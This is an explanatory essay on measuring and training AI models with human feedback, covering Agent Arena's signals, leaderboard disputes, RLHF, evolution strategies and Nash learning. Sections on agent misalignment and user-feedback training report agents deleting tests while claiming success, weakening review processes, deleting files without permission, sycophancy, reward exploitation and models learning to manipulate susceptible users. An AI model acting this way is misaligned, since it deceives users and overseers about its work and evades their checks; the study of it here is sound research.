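Longer experience doesn't guarantee a better verdict either. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved enormously since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The misjudgement is more instructive, because the developers were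 experts assessing their own work and could see the results. In a product survey, they would have reported being satisfied and more productive.

### Sessions with agents

Comparing two agent sessions side by side is often impractical. About 32% of sessions in Arena's agent mode ended with at least 128,000 tokens of context, roughly the length of a novel, and few people would read two sessions that long before voting. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, therefore relies on records of sessions with randomly assigned models instead of votes. The assigned model is the orchestrator, which decides what tools to use and when. In one week, users set 160,480 tasks, most often writing code (17.5%), research (10.8%), and planning and brainstorming (10.6%).

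Arena began with five signals.

| Signal | What Arena recorded |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last press of "approve" or "disapprove" for the task |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether the user's praise outnumbered complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after making an error at the command line |
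| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist |

The first three depend on the user and the last two on the agent's computer. For each signal, Arena compares a model's sessions with what would happen if every session got a model drawn evenly from the whole field:

$$\tau_m = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid m\,] - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m'} \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid m'\,]$$

Y is the outcome of a session, m is the model and M is the number of models. Arena estimates each average as a weighted mean of that model's sessions, giving more weight to recent ones. It then averages the effects across the signals to get what it originally called "net improvement". In Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting scored +20.35%, GPT-6 Astra +15.15% and GPT-6 Luna at low effort −4.80%.

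These numbers depend on which other models are present. If three models succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of sessions, their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model is added and succeeds in 20%, the average falls from 60% to 50%, and the effects of the first three become +20, +10 and 0, although none of them has improved. The differences between them stay the same, so their ranking doesn't change, but a model's score in June can't be compared directly with its score in October if the set of models has changed.

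Agent Arena resembles an A/B test, but it draws a new model for each session, whereas a product test keeps each person on one version for weeks. This lets Arena compare dozens of models quickly, but it can't attribute effects that build up over several sessions to any one model. For example, a user may slowly come to depend on agents for decisions, or learn to check the agents' work less carefully. A bad session may also leave the user in a worse mood for the next one and so hurt another model's results.

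The sessions also don't isolate the model from its harness, the software that supplies its tools and instructions. Arena tested 21 combinations of models and harnesses for coding and found that the harness could greatly affect cost even when success rates were similar. Agent Arena's method can also randomise the harness, but at launch Arena varied only the orchestrator.

### How the signals went wrong

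Two of the five signals rewarded models for making mistakes, and Arena replaced both in the autumn. One of them, steerability, originally counted only what happened after a user corrected the agent. Suppose model A makes mistakes in 10 tasks out of 100 and fixes 5 of them when corrected, while model B makes mistakes in 40 and fixes 30. A would score 50% and B 75%, even though B leaves 10 tasks broken and A only 5. Random assignment makes the two sets of 100 tasks comparable, but not the 10 tasks and the 40, because those were selected by each model's own mistakes.

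Since 30 September the signal has covered every turn that can be judged. A model therefore gets credit for getting things right the first time, and repeated corrections count against it more than a problem the agent fixes at once. Arena says the newest leading models needed fewer corrections, an advantage the old score did not capture.

The command-line signal had the same flaw, since it excluded sessions without errors. Its simple rules also misclassified some successful tests and empty searches as failures, missed other errors, and counted any later command that worked as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the failure. Since 12 October, an LLM judge has decided whether each command failed through the agent's fault. The score, renamed Bash Reliability, is now the number of these failures per command, and the new method changed many models' positions.

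Arena revised the whole leaderboard on 18 November. It retired the tool hallucination signal, introduced six more focused indexes, and anchored the scores to keep them stable, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. The overall index covered more than 10.9 million sessions. Anchoring should help with the shifting baseline, since adding a weak model would no longer raise the other models' scores.

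A combined score can still hide differences that matter to a buyer. On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked 69 models from 1,064,228 sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. But on task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 1,346 and Fable second with 1,338. Fable's overall lead presumably comes from praise, steerability and command-line reliability, the other three signals in the score. Its median task cost $33.11 and took an hour, compared with $8.60 and 26 minutes for Opus, so a buyer who only wants the job finished has little reason to pay four times as much for Fable.

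The hour's wait could also affect the score. Users who give up and leave may never press a button or type a complaint, so a slow model may get its verdicts mainly from patient people with important tasks. Thumbs feedback has the same problem, and randomising the sessions doesn't solve it. Arena could check for this by reporting how often each model's sessions end without a verdict.

### Failures that users don't see

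Another weakness of confirmed success is that users can approve unfinished work. Arena noticed that agents that leave part of a request undone sometimes present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent will press "approve", and if enough users do, bluffing raises the agent's score on the leaderboard.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from 8,600 real coding sessions studied at the research organisation Transluce. An agent was supposed to update a set of tests. It couldn't convert one test, so it deleted that test and noted the deletion in its reasoning. It then told the user, with a green tick, that the tests were converted. The summary looks like good work, and someone can see the fault only by comparing the summary with what the agent did.

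In the study's public dataset, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling of this kind, and 1.9% contained severe evasion of monitoring, such as weakening a review process without permission. These rates can't fairly rank the models because, as *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* points out, each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions. A model that people choose for their hardest projects may have more opportunities to fail.

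The main attraction of the Arena Alignment Index is that it assigns models at random, which removes that objection. It launched on 8 October 2026 and compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. Arena labels three kinds of failure: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Examples include deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that the agent never ran. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. Newer generations did better than older ones, but even the best models failed in consequential ways. The results also differ from capability rankings; GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, was only 13th on the Coding Index in November.

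Labelling mistakes matter more here than in ordinary votes because the failures are rare. If 2% of a model's sessions contain a real failure, and the labelling also wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, about a third of the flagged sessions will contain no failure. These false flags don't change the ranking if every model gets them at the same rate. But the rates may differ, because an agent that describes its work at length makes more claims that someone could call false than one that reports only "done".

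The index also averages about 3,300 sessions per model. A failure that occurs in 2% of sessions would appear about 67 times for each model, which is enough for a rough comparison. One that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would not appear at all for most models, so developers still need testers who deliberately look for rare failures.

### When coming back is a good sign

Companies like to measure retention, the share of users who return, because it is easy to log and hard to fake, and because people probably come back to things that help them. But related measures of use can rise when a product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in a test at Microsoft's Bing that gave users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked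 on more advertisements.

The explanation becomes clear if one splits the total:

$$\frac{\text{searches}}{\text{user}} = \frac{\text{visits}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{searches}}{\text{visit}}$$

Better search results should lead to more visits, because people trust the site, but fewer searches per visit, because they find what they need sooner. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend visits per user as the measure of success. Similarly, a rise in a chatbot's messages per conversation may mean that people enjoy talking to it or that they have to repeat their questions.

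Visits are a better guide for search because people can usually tell whether they found the page they wanted. Flattery can make people return to a chatbot that hasn't helped them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

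If people behave as they said they would, the sycophantic version would win an A/B test that measured satisfaction and retention, and a larger test would make that result more certain. The experiments measured what people intended to do about their conflicts and didn't track what happened later, so they can't show how much lasting harm resulted. But they do show that the sycophancy that makes the advice worse can also increase people's wish to return.

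Retention is therefore good evidence when people find out whether the help worked before they decide whether to return. A programmer can run the code and find out within minutes. Someone who asked about a tax form may not learn of a mistake until a year later, and someone who asked whether to forgive a friend may never learn how the friend would have responded to a different choice. Good help can also lower retention, because a pupil who has learned the material no longer needs the tutor, and a person who has repaired a friendship has less need to talk to a chatbot about it.

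Retention can influence which model a company releases even if nobody is trying to raise it. Lambert wrote in May 2025 that, according to people who trained models' behaviour at several labs, raising retention was nowhere near their list of concerns. That may well have been true of their own work, but if usage patterns help decide between two candidate models, the one people find harder to stop using has an advantage.

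Developers could reduce that advantage by asking for feedback later. If they asked users a month after a conversation about a job or a marriage whether the advice still seems right, the answers would reveal regrets that a thumbs-up on the day can't. A company could also compare slow effects by keeping a small random group of users on the old version for six months, as long as it asked both groups about their lives as well as counting their visits.

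## Training on each kind of feedback

An A/B test or a six-month survey can show that an update made people worse off, but not which of the model's billions of weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to change. A judgement of a response is more useful for this because it identifies text that the model should write more or less often.

### From a vote to a change in the weights

A developer usually starts by training a reward model with the objective from the wine-stain example, which raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. The strength of each correction is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the actual vote. In that example p was 38%, so the strength is 0.62. If p were 95%, it would be only 0.05. The votes that the reward model rated least likely therefore change it most, and these can include careless votes as well as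 thoughtful ones.

The reward model then scores responses from the model that the developer wants to improve. *JoyVoice* (2025), a paper on synthetic speech, sets out the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability.

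Reinforcement learning improves this objective by trial and error. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several responses to the same prompt. Each response gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers about the rug earn 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.0, their advantages are about +1.5, 0, −0.3 and −1.2. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the last one much less likely.

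Response-level feedback solves most of the problem of credit assignment, which is working out what deserves the praise or blame for a result, because each reward belongs to one response. But the reward doesn't identify which part of the response was good. If the first answer includes a bad tip about hot water, rewarding that answer makes the tip more likely along with the rest. Training corrects the mistake only if other answers with the tip tend to score worse than answers without it.

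Subtracting the average also removes anything the four scores have in common, such as the difficulty of the prompt. If all four responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, where a model nearly always complied with certain harmful requests. They added a safety instruction to the prompts during training so that some responses would be safe enough to reward, then removed it for testing.

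### Moving the weights with a score for the whole model

The simplest use of a whole-model score is to choose between finished models, such as checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) or models trained with different recipes. Choosing one of 16 checkpoints provides at most four bits of information, and the chosen model can't be better than the best of the 16.

Evolution strategies use whole-model scores to create new models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. At each step they made 30 variants of the model by adding small random numbers to every weight, scored each variant on a set of tasks, and updated the original:

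$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \alpha\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\, \varepsilon_n$$

Here θ is the full list of weights (not the arena strength, which uses the same symbol), and ε is the random change that produced variant n. N is the number of variants, and α sets the step size. Z is the variant's score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation.

A model with only two weights shows why this works. Suppose four variants score as follows.

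| Change to first weight | Change to second weight | Score | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 70 | +1.21 |
| +1 | −1 | 66 | +0.73 |
| −1 | +1 | 54 | −0.73 |
| −1 | −1 | 50 | −1.21 |

The formula raises the first weight by 0.97α and the second by 0.24α, because raising the first is associated with a gain of 16 points and raising the second with a gain of 4. It assigns credit directly to the weights, using the correlation between each random change and the total score, so it doesn't require knowing which answers improved.

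With billions of weights and only 30 variants, the estimate should be very inaccurate. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) gives a formula for the error when scores change linearly over small steps. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and 30 random directions, the expected squared error is about 560,000 times the squared length of the true direction of improvement. Training can still succeed if the score is nearly flat in most directions, because errors in those directions don't harm performance on the task. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that the score is this flat for language models.

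### Does it work as well as reinforcement learning?

Qiu and colleagues tested their method mainly on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers, such as 100, 50, 6 and 3, to reach a target, such as 950. Using the same number of scored answers, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points across seven models, compared with 21 for GRPO.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight cases. Most gaps were four points or less. The two teams' Countdown results for the same models help explain the disagreement.

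| Model | Method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Evolution strategies | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GRPO | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Evolution strategies | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GRPO | 14.5% | 37.6% |

(The GRPO figures from Qiu and colleagues are the better of their two settings.)

The teams' results differ most for GRPO, so the advantage originally reported for evolution strategies may be due more to how well each team ran GRPO than to evolution strategies themselves. The two methods appear comparable on some reasoning tasks, but the evidence does not show that evolution strategies are better.

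Abdi and colleagues also found that as they trained a model on Countdown with evolution strategies, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by about 10% from its peak and kept falling after Countdown scores had levelled off. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO. Errors in the estimated direction probably explain much of this. A change that makes no difference to arithmetic puzzles may still damage other abilities, and a score based only on puzzles won't show the damage.

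Latif and colleagues tried to limit the damage by pulling the weights back towards their starting values at each step. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests, then tested it on 200 new harmful requests, with eight responses to each.

| Version | Unsafe responses | Accuracy on 200 maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 13.8% | 91.5% |
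| Evolution strategies with the pull | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The pull clearly helped, since the two evolution runs were otherwise the same. The comparison with GRPO is weaker because GRPO trained on 1,000 prompts and the evolution runs on 30, each method was run only once, and the same Claude model supplied the training scores and judged the final test.

### What it costs, and who supplies the scores

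Reinforcement learning calculates how each weight affected each response, which takes a lot of memory and, on large clusters, a lot of communication between machines. Evolution strategies only need to run the model. A machine can recreate any variant from the random seed used to generate it, so machines need to share little more than seeds and scores.

The savings depend on the setting. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reduced the search to a few thousand numbers that control a small add-on to the model. On 128 GPUs, it brought a 32-billion-parameter model to a target accuracy in mathematics up to 7.8 times faster than GRPO that also trained only an add-on. Training only an add-on can reduce accuracy. On a test of following instructions with an 8-billion-parameter model, ESSA scored 55.5%, compared with 48.3% for GRPO on an add-on and 69.2% for GRPO on all the weights.

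Other work reduces the computation needed to search all the weights. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) build each random change from two thin matrices, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. With large populations, this makes evolution strategies about a hundred times faster, and Sarkar and colleagues report results competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. Their method scores every change together with its mirror image. Kaya and Hashemi instead compare each variant with the average of the others. In the same training time, this gained an 8-billion-parameter model 14.1 percentage points on a set of school maths problems.

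A method that uses less computation can require more judging. In the experiment on VibeThinker, evolution strategies used an estimated 3.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and GRPO 4.4 × 10¹⁷, but evolution strategies needed 90,000 training responses and GRPO 19,200. These estimates exclude the judge, which had to grade almost five times as many responses for evolution strategies. If people graded those responses at one minute each, it would take them 1,500 hours.

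That is why the scores in this work usually come from programs. Software checked the arithmetic in Countdown, a Claude model graded VibeThinker's answers, and Korotyshova and colleagues used reward models for tasks that depend on human preference. The "whole-model score" in these experiments is an average of scores for single responses, and evolution strategies discard the information about which response received which score.

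Training on human votes about whole models would take far too many votes. Measuring the win rate of one slightly altered copy of a model with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 votes. An update that compares 30 copies would therefore take 75,000 votes, and 300 updates would take 22.5 million, more than a quarter of all the votes Arena had collected by June 2026. Training can work with noisier scores, which take fewer votes, but the copies' win rates may also differ by less than a point, and detecting such small differences would take more.

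Evolution strategies would make more sense for faults that appear only when outputs are compared. A program could score each variant by how often it tells both sides of the same quarrel that they aren't at fault, or by how many of its metaphors for time involve rivers. Evolution strategies can use such a score directly, while reinforcement learning would have to divide it among the responses. The experiments described here all averaged the scores of separate responses, so they don't test this use of evolution strategies.

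### Making preference between models the objective

A model-level goal doesn't require model-level feedback. Munos and colleagues, whose formula for the win rate between two policies appeared at the start, propose to train for that win rate directly. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for the policy with the best worst-case result against any rival:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

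This policy is a Nash equilibrium, so no rival policy can beat it more than half the time. It is the same idea as the maximal lottery, but with responses in place of models.

The difference from ordinary reward training shows up when preferences form a cycle, as in an example from Munos and colleagues. To adapt their example to wedding toasts, suppose 30% of people prefer a funny toast to a sentimental one, 35% prefer a sentimental toast to a short one, and 35% prefer a short toast to a funny one. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs.

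| Toast | Average win rate | Share under Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sentimental | 51.25% | 35% |
| Short | 50% | 30% |
| Funny | 48.75% | 35% |

A reward model gives the sentimental toast the highest score, and a model trained hard enough on that score will write only that toast, even though the funny toast beats it 65% to 35%. The Nash policy chooses among all three at random. This seems fairer to the different groups when the task is writing a toast, but few patients asking about a mole would want the model to choose between conflicting answers this way.

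Nash learning also doesn't guarantee variety. The model with only one joke can still satisfy the objective, because the win rate doesn't measure repetition, even when it is the training target.

The training itself uses response comparisons. The current model writes one response, and an alternative policy, such as a blend of the current and original models, writes another. A preference model reads both responses together and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the current model's response. This probability is the reward. Unlike a reward model, the preference model doesn't have to give each response a fixed score, so it can represent the cycle among the toasts.

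A later method, Direct Nash Optimization, defines the reward of a response as its expected win rate against the current model's own responses:

$$r_t(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

This compares a single response with a whole model, which would take too many comparisons to calculate exactly, so the practical version uses an approximation. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and tested it on two models. For each prompt, an LLM rated several of the model's answers and one from a stronger teacher model. The researchers then paired answers with clearly different ratings and trained the model to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o had risen from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral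 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%.

These gains are weak evidence for the Nash objective. Each answer gets a single rating, and single ratings can't form a cycle, so the practical version gives up much of what distinguishes Nash learning from reward training. Removing the teacher's answers was one of several changes that each cost 6 to 10 points, which suggests that the model improved partly by learning from a better writer. In the main runs GPT-4o was the teacher, the rater and the final judge. Its own taste probably doesn't explain everything, though, because runs with a different rater kept 62% of the gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral. (All the runs date from 2024.)

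### Whether an accurate reward model trains a better model

Nearly all of these methods rely on an automatic judge of responses, and the obvious way to choose one is by how often it agrees with people. A poor choice is expensive, since LMArena estimated in October 2024 that training a model on such a judge costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. It gave this estimate when it introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, tests meant to predict whether a reward model would produce a good model.

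To check tests of reward models, Frick, Li and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B with different reward models and collected about 12,000 arena votes on the results (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024). Accuracy on human preferences from the arena predicted well which copies people liked, but RewardBench scores did not. Accuracy can therefore be informative, depending on the test pairs, though this result comes from one base model and one training method and may not hold for others.

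There are also reasons why no accuracy score can be enough. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a model extremely slowly if it gives that model's likely responses almost the same score. Accuracy records only which of two scores is higher. Suppose two reward models always put the better answer first, one by a gap of 0.1 and the other by 1. With β at 0.2, the formula for the trained model multiplies the odds of the better answer by 1.6 in the first case and by 148 in the second. (GRPO's rescaling would remove this particular difference, though it would also magnify any noise in the scores.)

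Training also changes the responses that the reward model judges. A reward model might be right about 99% of test pairs but give the highest score to any answer that ends with a certain compliment. Hardly any test pairs contain the compliment, so the flaw barely affects accuracy. But once the model being trained happens to write the compliment, the reward makes it more and more common, until the reward model is wrong about most of the responses it scores.

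*The Verification Horizon* (2026), on rewards for coding agents, reports a similar problem with web pages. When a judge only reads the code and looks at the page, models learn to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. A judge that operates the page avoids this, because extra code that does nothing earns no credit. *Strong Reward Only*, a study of image models, finds that training on many rewards at once doesn't by itself prevent models from exploiting them, and that much depends on how reliable each reward is.

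The best test is therefore to train a model and ask people to compare it with the original.

### Arena's votes as training data

Arena published two such tests in the autumn of 2026. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the first, which trained models using 5 million votes on pairs of images and rewards based on rubrics (explicit lists of requirements). The models then competed in live, blind battles on the image leaderboard.

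| Model | Arena score |
|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, original | 1132.8 |
| FLUX.2-dev after the first stage of training | 1190.3 |
| FLUX.2-dev after the third stage | 1202.1 |
| Best open model until then (Ideogram 4.0 Quality) | 1204.0 |
| Ideogram 4 after the first stage | 1223.5 |

FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points in all, enough to win about 60% of battles against its original version. The image generation settings stayed the same, so the improvement was due to the training. Most of the gain came in the first stage.

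The second test concerned web applications, where votes are harder to use because visitors may vote before they have tried anything. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 comparisons of websites and kept only those where the visitor spent between one and ten minutes with the sites. It also dropped ties, sites that failed to build and nearly identical pairs. A reward model trained on 20,160 human preferences predicted the preferred site 70.8% of the time, barely better than an LLM judge at 69.1%.

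Arena reports that reinforcement learning with a reward model based only on interaction raised the model's score by 50 points, enough to win about 57% of battles against the untrained version. If that reward model was about as accurate as the one above, agreeing with voters 70% of the time is enough for useful training. This is not very surprising, since even a perfect judge would often disagree with individual votes. Testing whether the extra 1.7 points of accuracy mattered would require training a second model with the LLM judge.

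Both results come from the site whose visitors supplied the preferences, so they are good evidence that training can satisfy those visitors but weaker evidence that the images and websites serve other people better.

### Training on the reactions of live users

Companies can also train on their own users' behavior instead of using an arena. This data is plentiful and comes from real tasks, but the model can influence the users whose reactions it is trained on. The best-known case is OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

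*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more deliberate attempt, in which developers trained a reward model to predict which chatbot responses would get a "Love" reaction, then combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety. In live A/B tests, Love reactions rose by 28%. The chatbot also began to exploit the new reward, so the developers had to balance it carefully against the other two.

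In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on the approval of simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and travel booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

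Credit assignment allows training to encourage a harmful answer for one kind of user without changing the answers that others get. The reward applies to a response in its context, which includes what the user has revealed about themselves. The model's average approval might even rise slightly, because the manipulated users approve.

As safeguards, Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety training into the process and using an LLM judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data. Each helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by leading to subtler manipulation. A filter removes only the manipulation it detects, so training still rewards any that it misses. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem, probably because their prompts don't resemble the users the models had learned to target.

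## Choosing and tuning models by their arena score

Voters can shape a model even if its developer never trains on their votes. The developer builds several versions, tests them all on an arena under codenames, and releases the one with the highest score. This doesn't change any version's weights, but it selects for traits that voters like. If the developer builds its next batch from the winner, those traits accumulate from round to round.

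### How far luck raises the best score

Suppose ten versions of a model are equally good, and each measured score differs from the true score by an independent, normally distributed error. The highest of the ten scores will exceed the true score by 1.54 standard errors on average. It has an even chance of exceeding it by more than 1.5 standard errors, because each score has a 93.3% chance of falling below that level, and the chance that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, or about one half.

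With evenly matched opponents, the standard error of an arena score is about 347/√n points after n votes.

| Equally good versions tested | Average overshoot in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Ten points is more than the gap between first and second place on the November leaderboard.

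In practice the versions differ, so choosing among them also brings real gains. Suppose their general usefulness varies with a standard deviation of 15 points. Their particular appeal to arena visitors, through a chatty tone for example, varies independently by another 15, and the random error after 3,000 votes is 6.3. The combined standard deviation is about 22 points, so the highest-scoring of ten versions should score about 34 points above the average. In proportion to the squares of the three standard deviations, 15.6 points of that gain come from usefulness, 15.6 from arena appeal and 2.8 from luck.

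More votes from the same kind of visitor would remove only the 2.8 points. The model would keep winning arena battles at the higher rate, but half of that lasting advantage would not benefit people with other tastes.

### Who tested in private

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how companies used this strategy on Chatbot Arena. They combined public and private records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The records left out private tests, so the researchers also ran a script that took part in 5,864 battles on the site from January to March 2025. The script asked the models who they were, which kept its votes out of the rankings.

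"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main arena, but none from university labs. Meta had 16 more on the image arena. These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' answers about their identity, and some of LMArena's own experimental systems gave their name as ChatGPT. The period included the run-up to Meta's Llama 4 launch, so 27 may be unusually high for the company.

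Singh and colleagues concluded that an unstated policy let a few favoured providers test many versions and publish only the best. LMArena denies this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, citing a public policy on unreleased models dating from March 2024 and saying that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It says large labs tested more because they build more models. LMArena adds that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, whose research lab led the study, and that this was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

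The nine tests are weak evidence of equal treatment, because Cohere submitted private versions for the study and, according to Singh and colleagues, had never done so before. LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple versions. This suggests that providers already had permission but that a smaller lab could easily have been unaware of it.

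### The disputed 100 points

Singh and colleagues simulated how much a provider could gain by choosing the highest-scoring version of its model. Their summary puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions, the figure that The Decoder, a technology news site, reported. The fuller account in the May 2025 revision gives about 50 points for twenty versions. By the arithmetic above, the first figure requires the scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second requires 27 points.

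In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected that the researchers had drawn scores from a bell curve and chosen its width, which determined the answer. The revised simulation generates battles and fits Bradley-Terry scores to them, but it still assumes the spread among versions. LMArena ran its own simulation based on real arena data and found a gain of about 11 points for 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each. For the same case, an appendix by Singh and colleagues gives 18 points, using an approximation that tends to overestimate the gain. The exact bell-curve figure is 14.

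The two sides therefore nearly agree that most of the 50 or 100 points comes from real differences between versions, not luck. LMArena argues that finding the best version is part of a benchmark's job. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that this is unfair if only some providers can do it. In one of their simulations, a provider with weaker models on average overtakes a stronger rival by testing several versions while the rival submits one.

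Both arguments have merit because they concern different uses of the ranking. Someone choosing a model wants to know how good the released version is, and it doesn't matter how many others the company discarded. But someone who infers from the ranking that the first company builds better models will be wrong.

### Two experiments on the live arena

Singh and colleagues also submitted two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the scores were consistent with equal models because their confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but a provider that could publish either score would still publish 1,069 and gain 17 points by luck.

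The second experiment compared two versions of Aya Vision 32B, both strong candidates for release by Cohere's internal measures. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least some of it is probably real. It fits the spread in the revised simulation better than the larger spread behind the 100-point figure, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish how much versions usually differ.

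### Access to data

A provider that tests more versions also sees more of the prompts visitors write. When a company serves its model through its own interface, it receives every prompt sent to that model. Providers whose models ran on someone else's servers had to rely on public data or request a sample of up to 20%. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) had together received 29.7%.

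LMArena disputed an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models because that figure left out open-weight models such as Llama. LMArena counted 40.9%. The revised paper gives 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, or 38.6% together, which mostly resolves the disagreement.

Matchmaking added to the imbalance. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, compared with 3.3% for the busiest model from Reka, a small company. These figures are maximums from samples of 100 to 200 battles a day, so they are biased upward, like the best of ten scores, especially for companies with many models. But that bias is too small to explain the gap. LMArena attributed the gap to its practice of showing high-scoring models more often, whoever made them.

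Old prompts can help a company prepare for new ones. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies.

To measure how much arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from arena battles. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, using GPT-4o as the judge.

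| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. LMArena replied that this result is not evidence about Chatbot Arena, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts with an LLM judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the arena's. But a test can rank ordinary models well and still exaggerate the gain of a model trained on similar data. The arena examples may also have been better training material than the Cohere data they replaced, whether or not they resembled the test.

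The size of the effect on live votes is therefore unknown, but there is now little doubt about its direction, because Arena later raised models' live scores by training on its visitors' preferences. The small drop on MMLU is weak evidence of harm, but it does suggest that the gain in chat didn't extend to general knowledge.

### Models that stop competing

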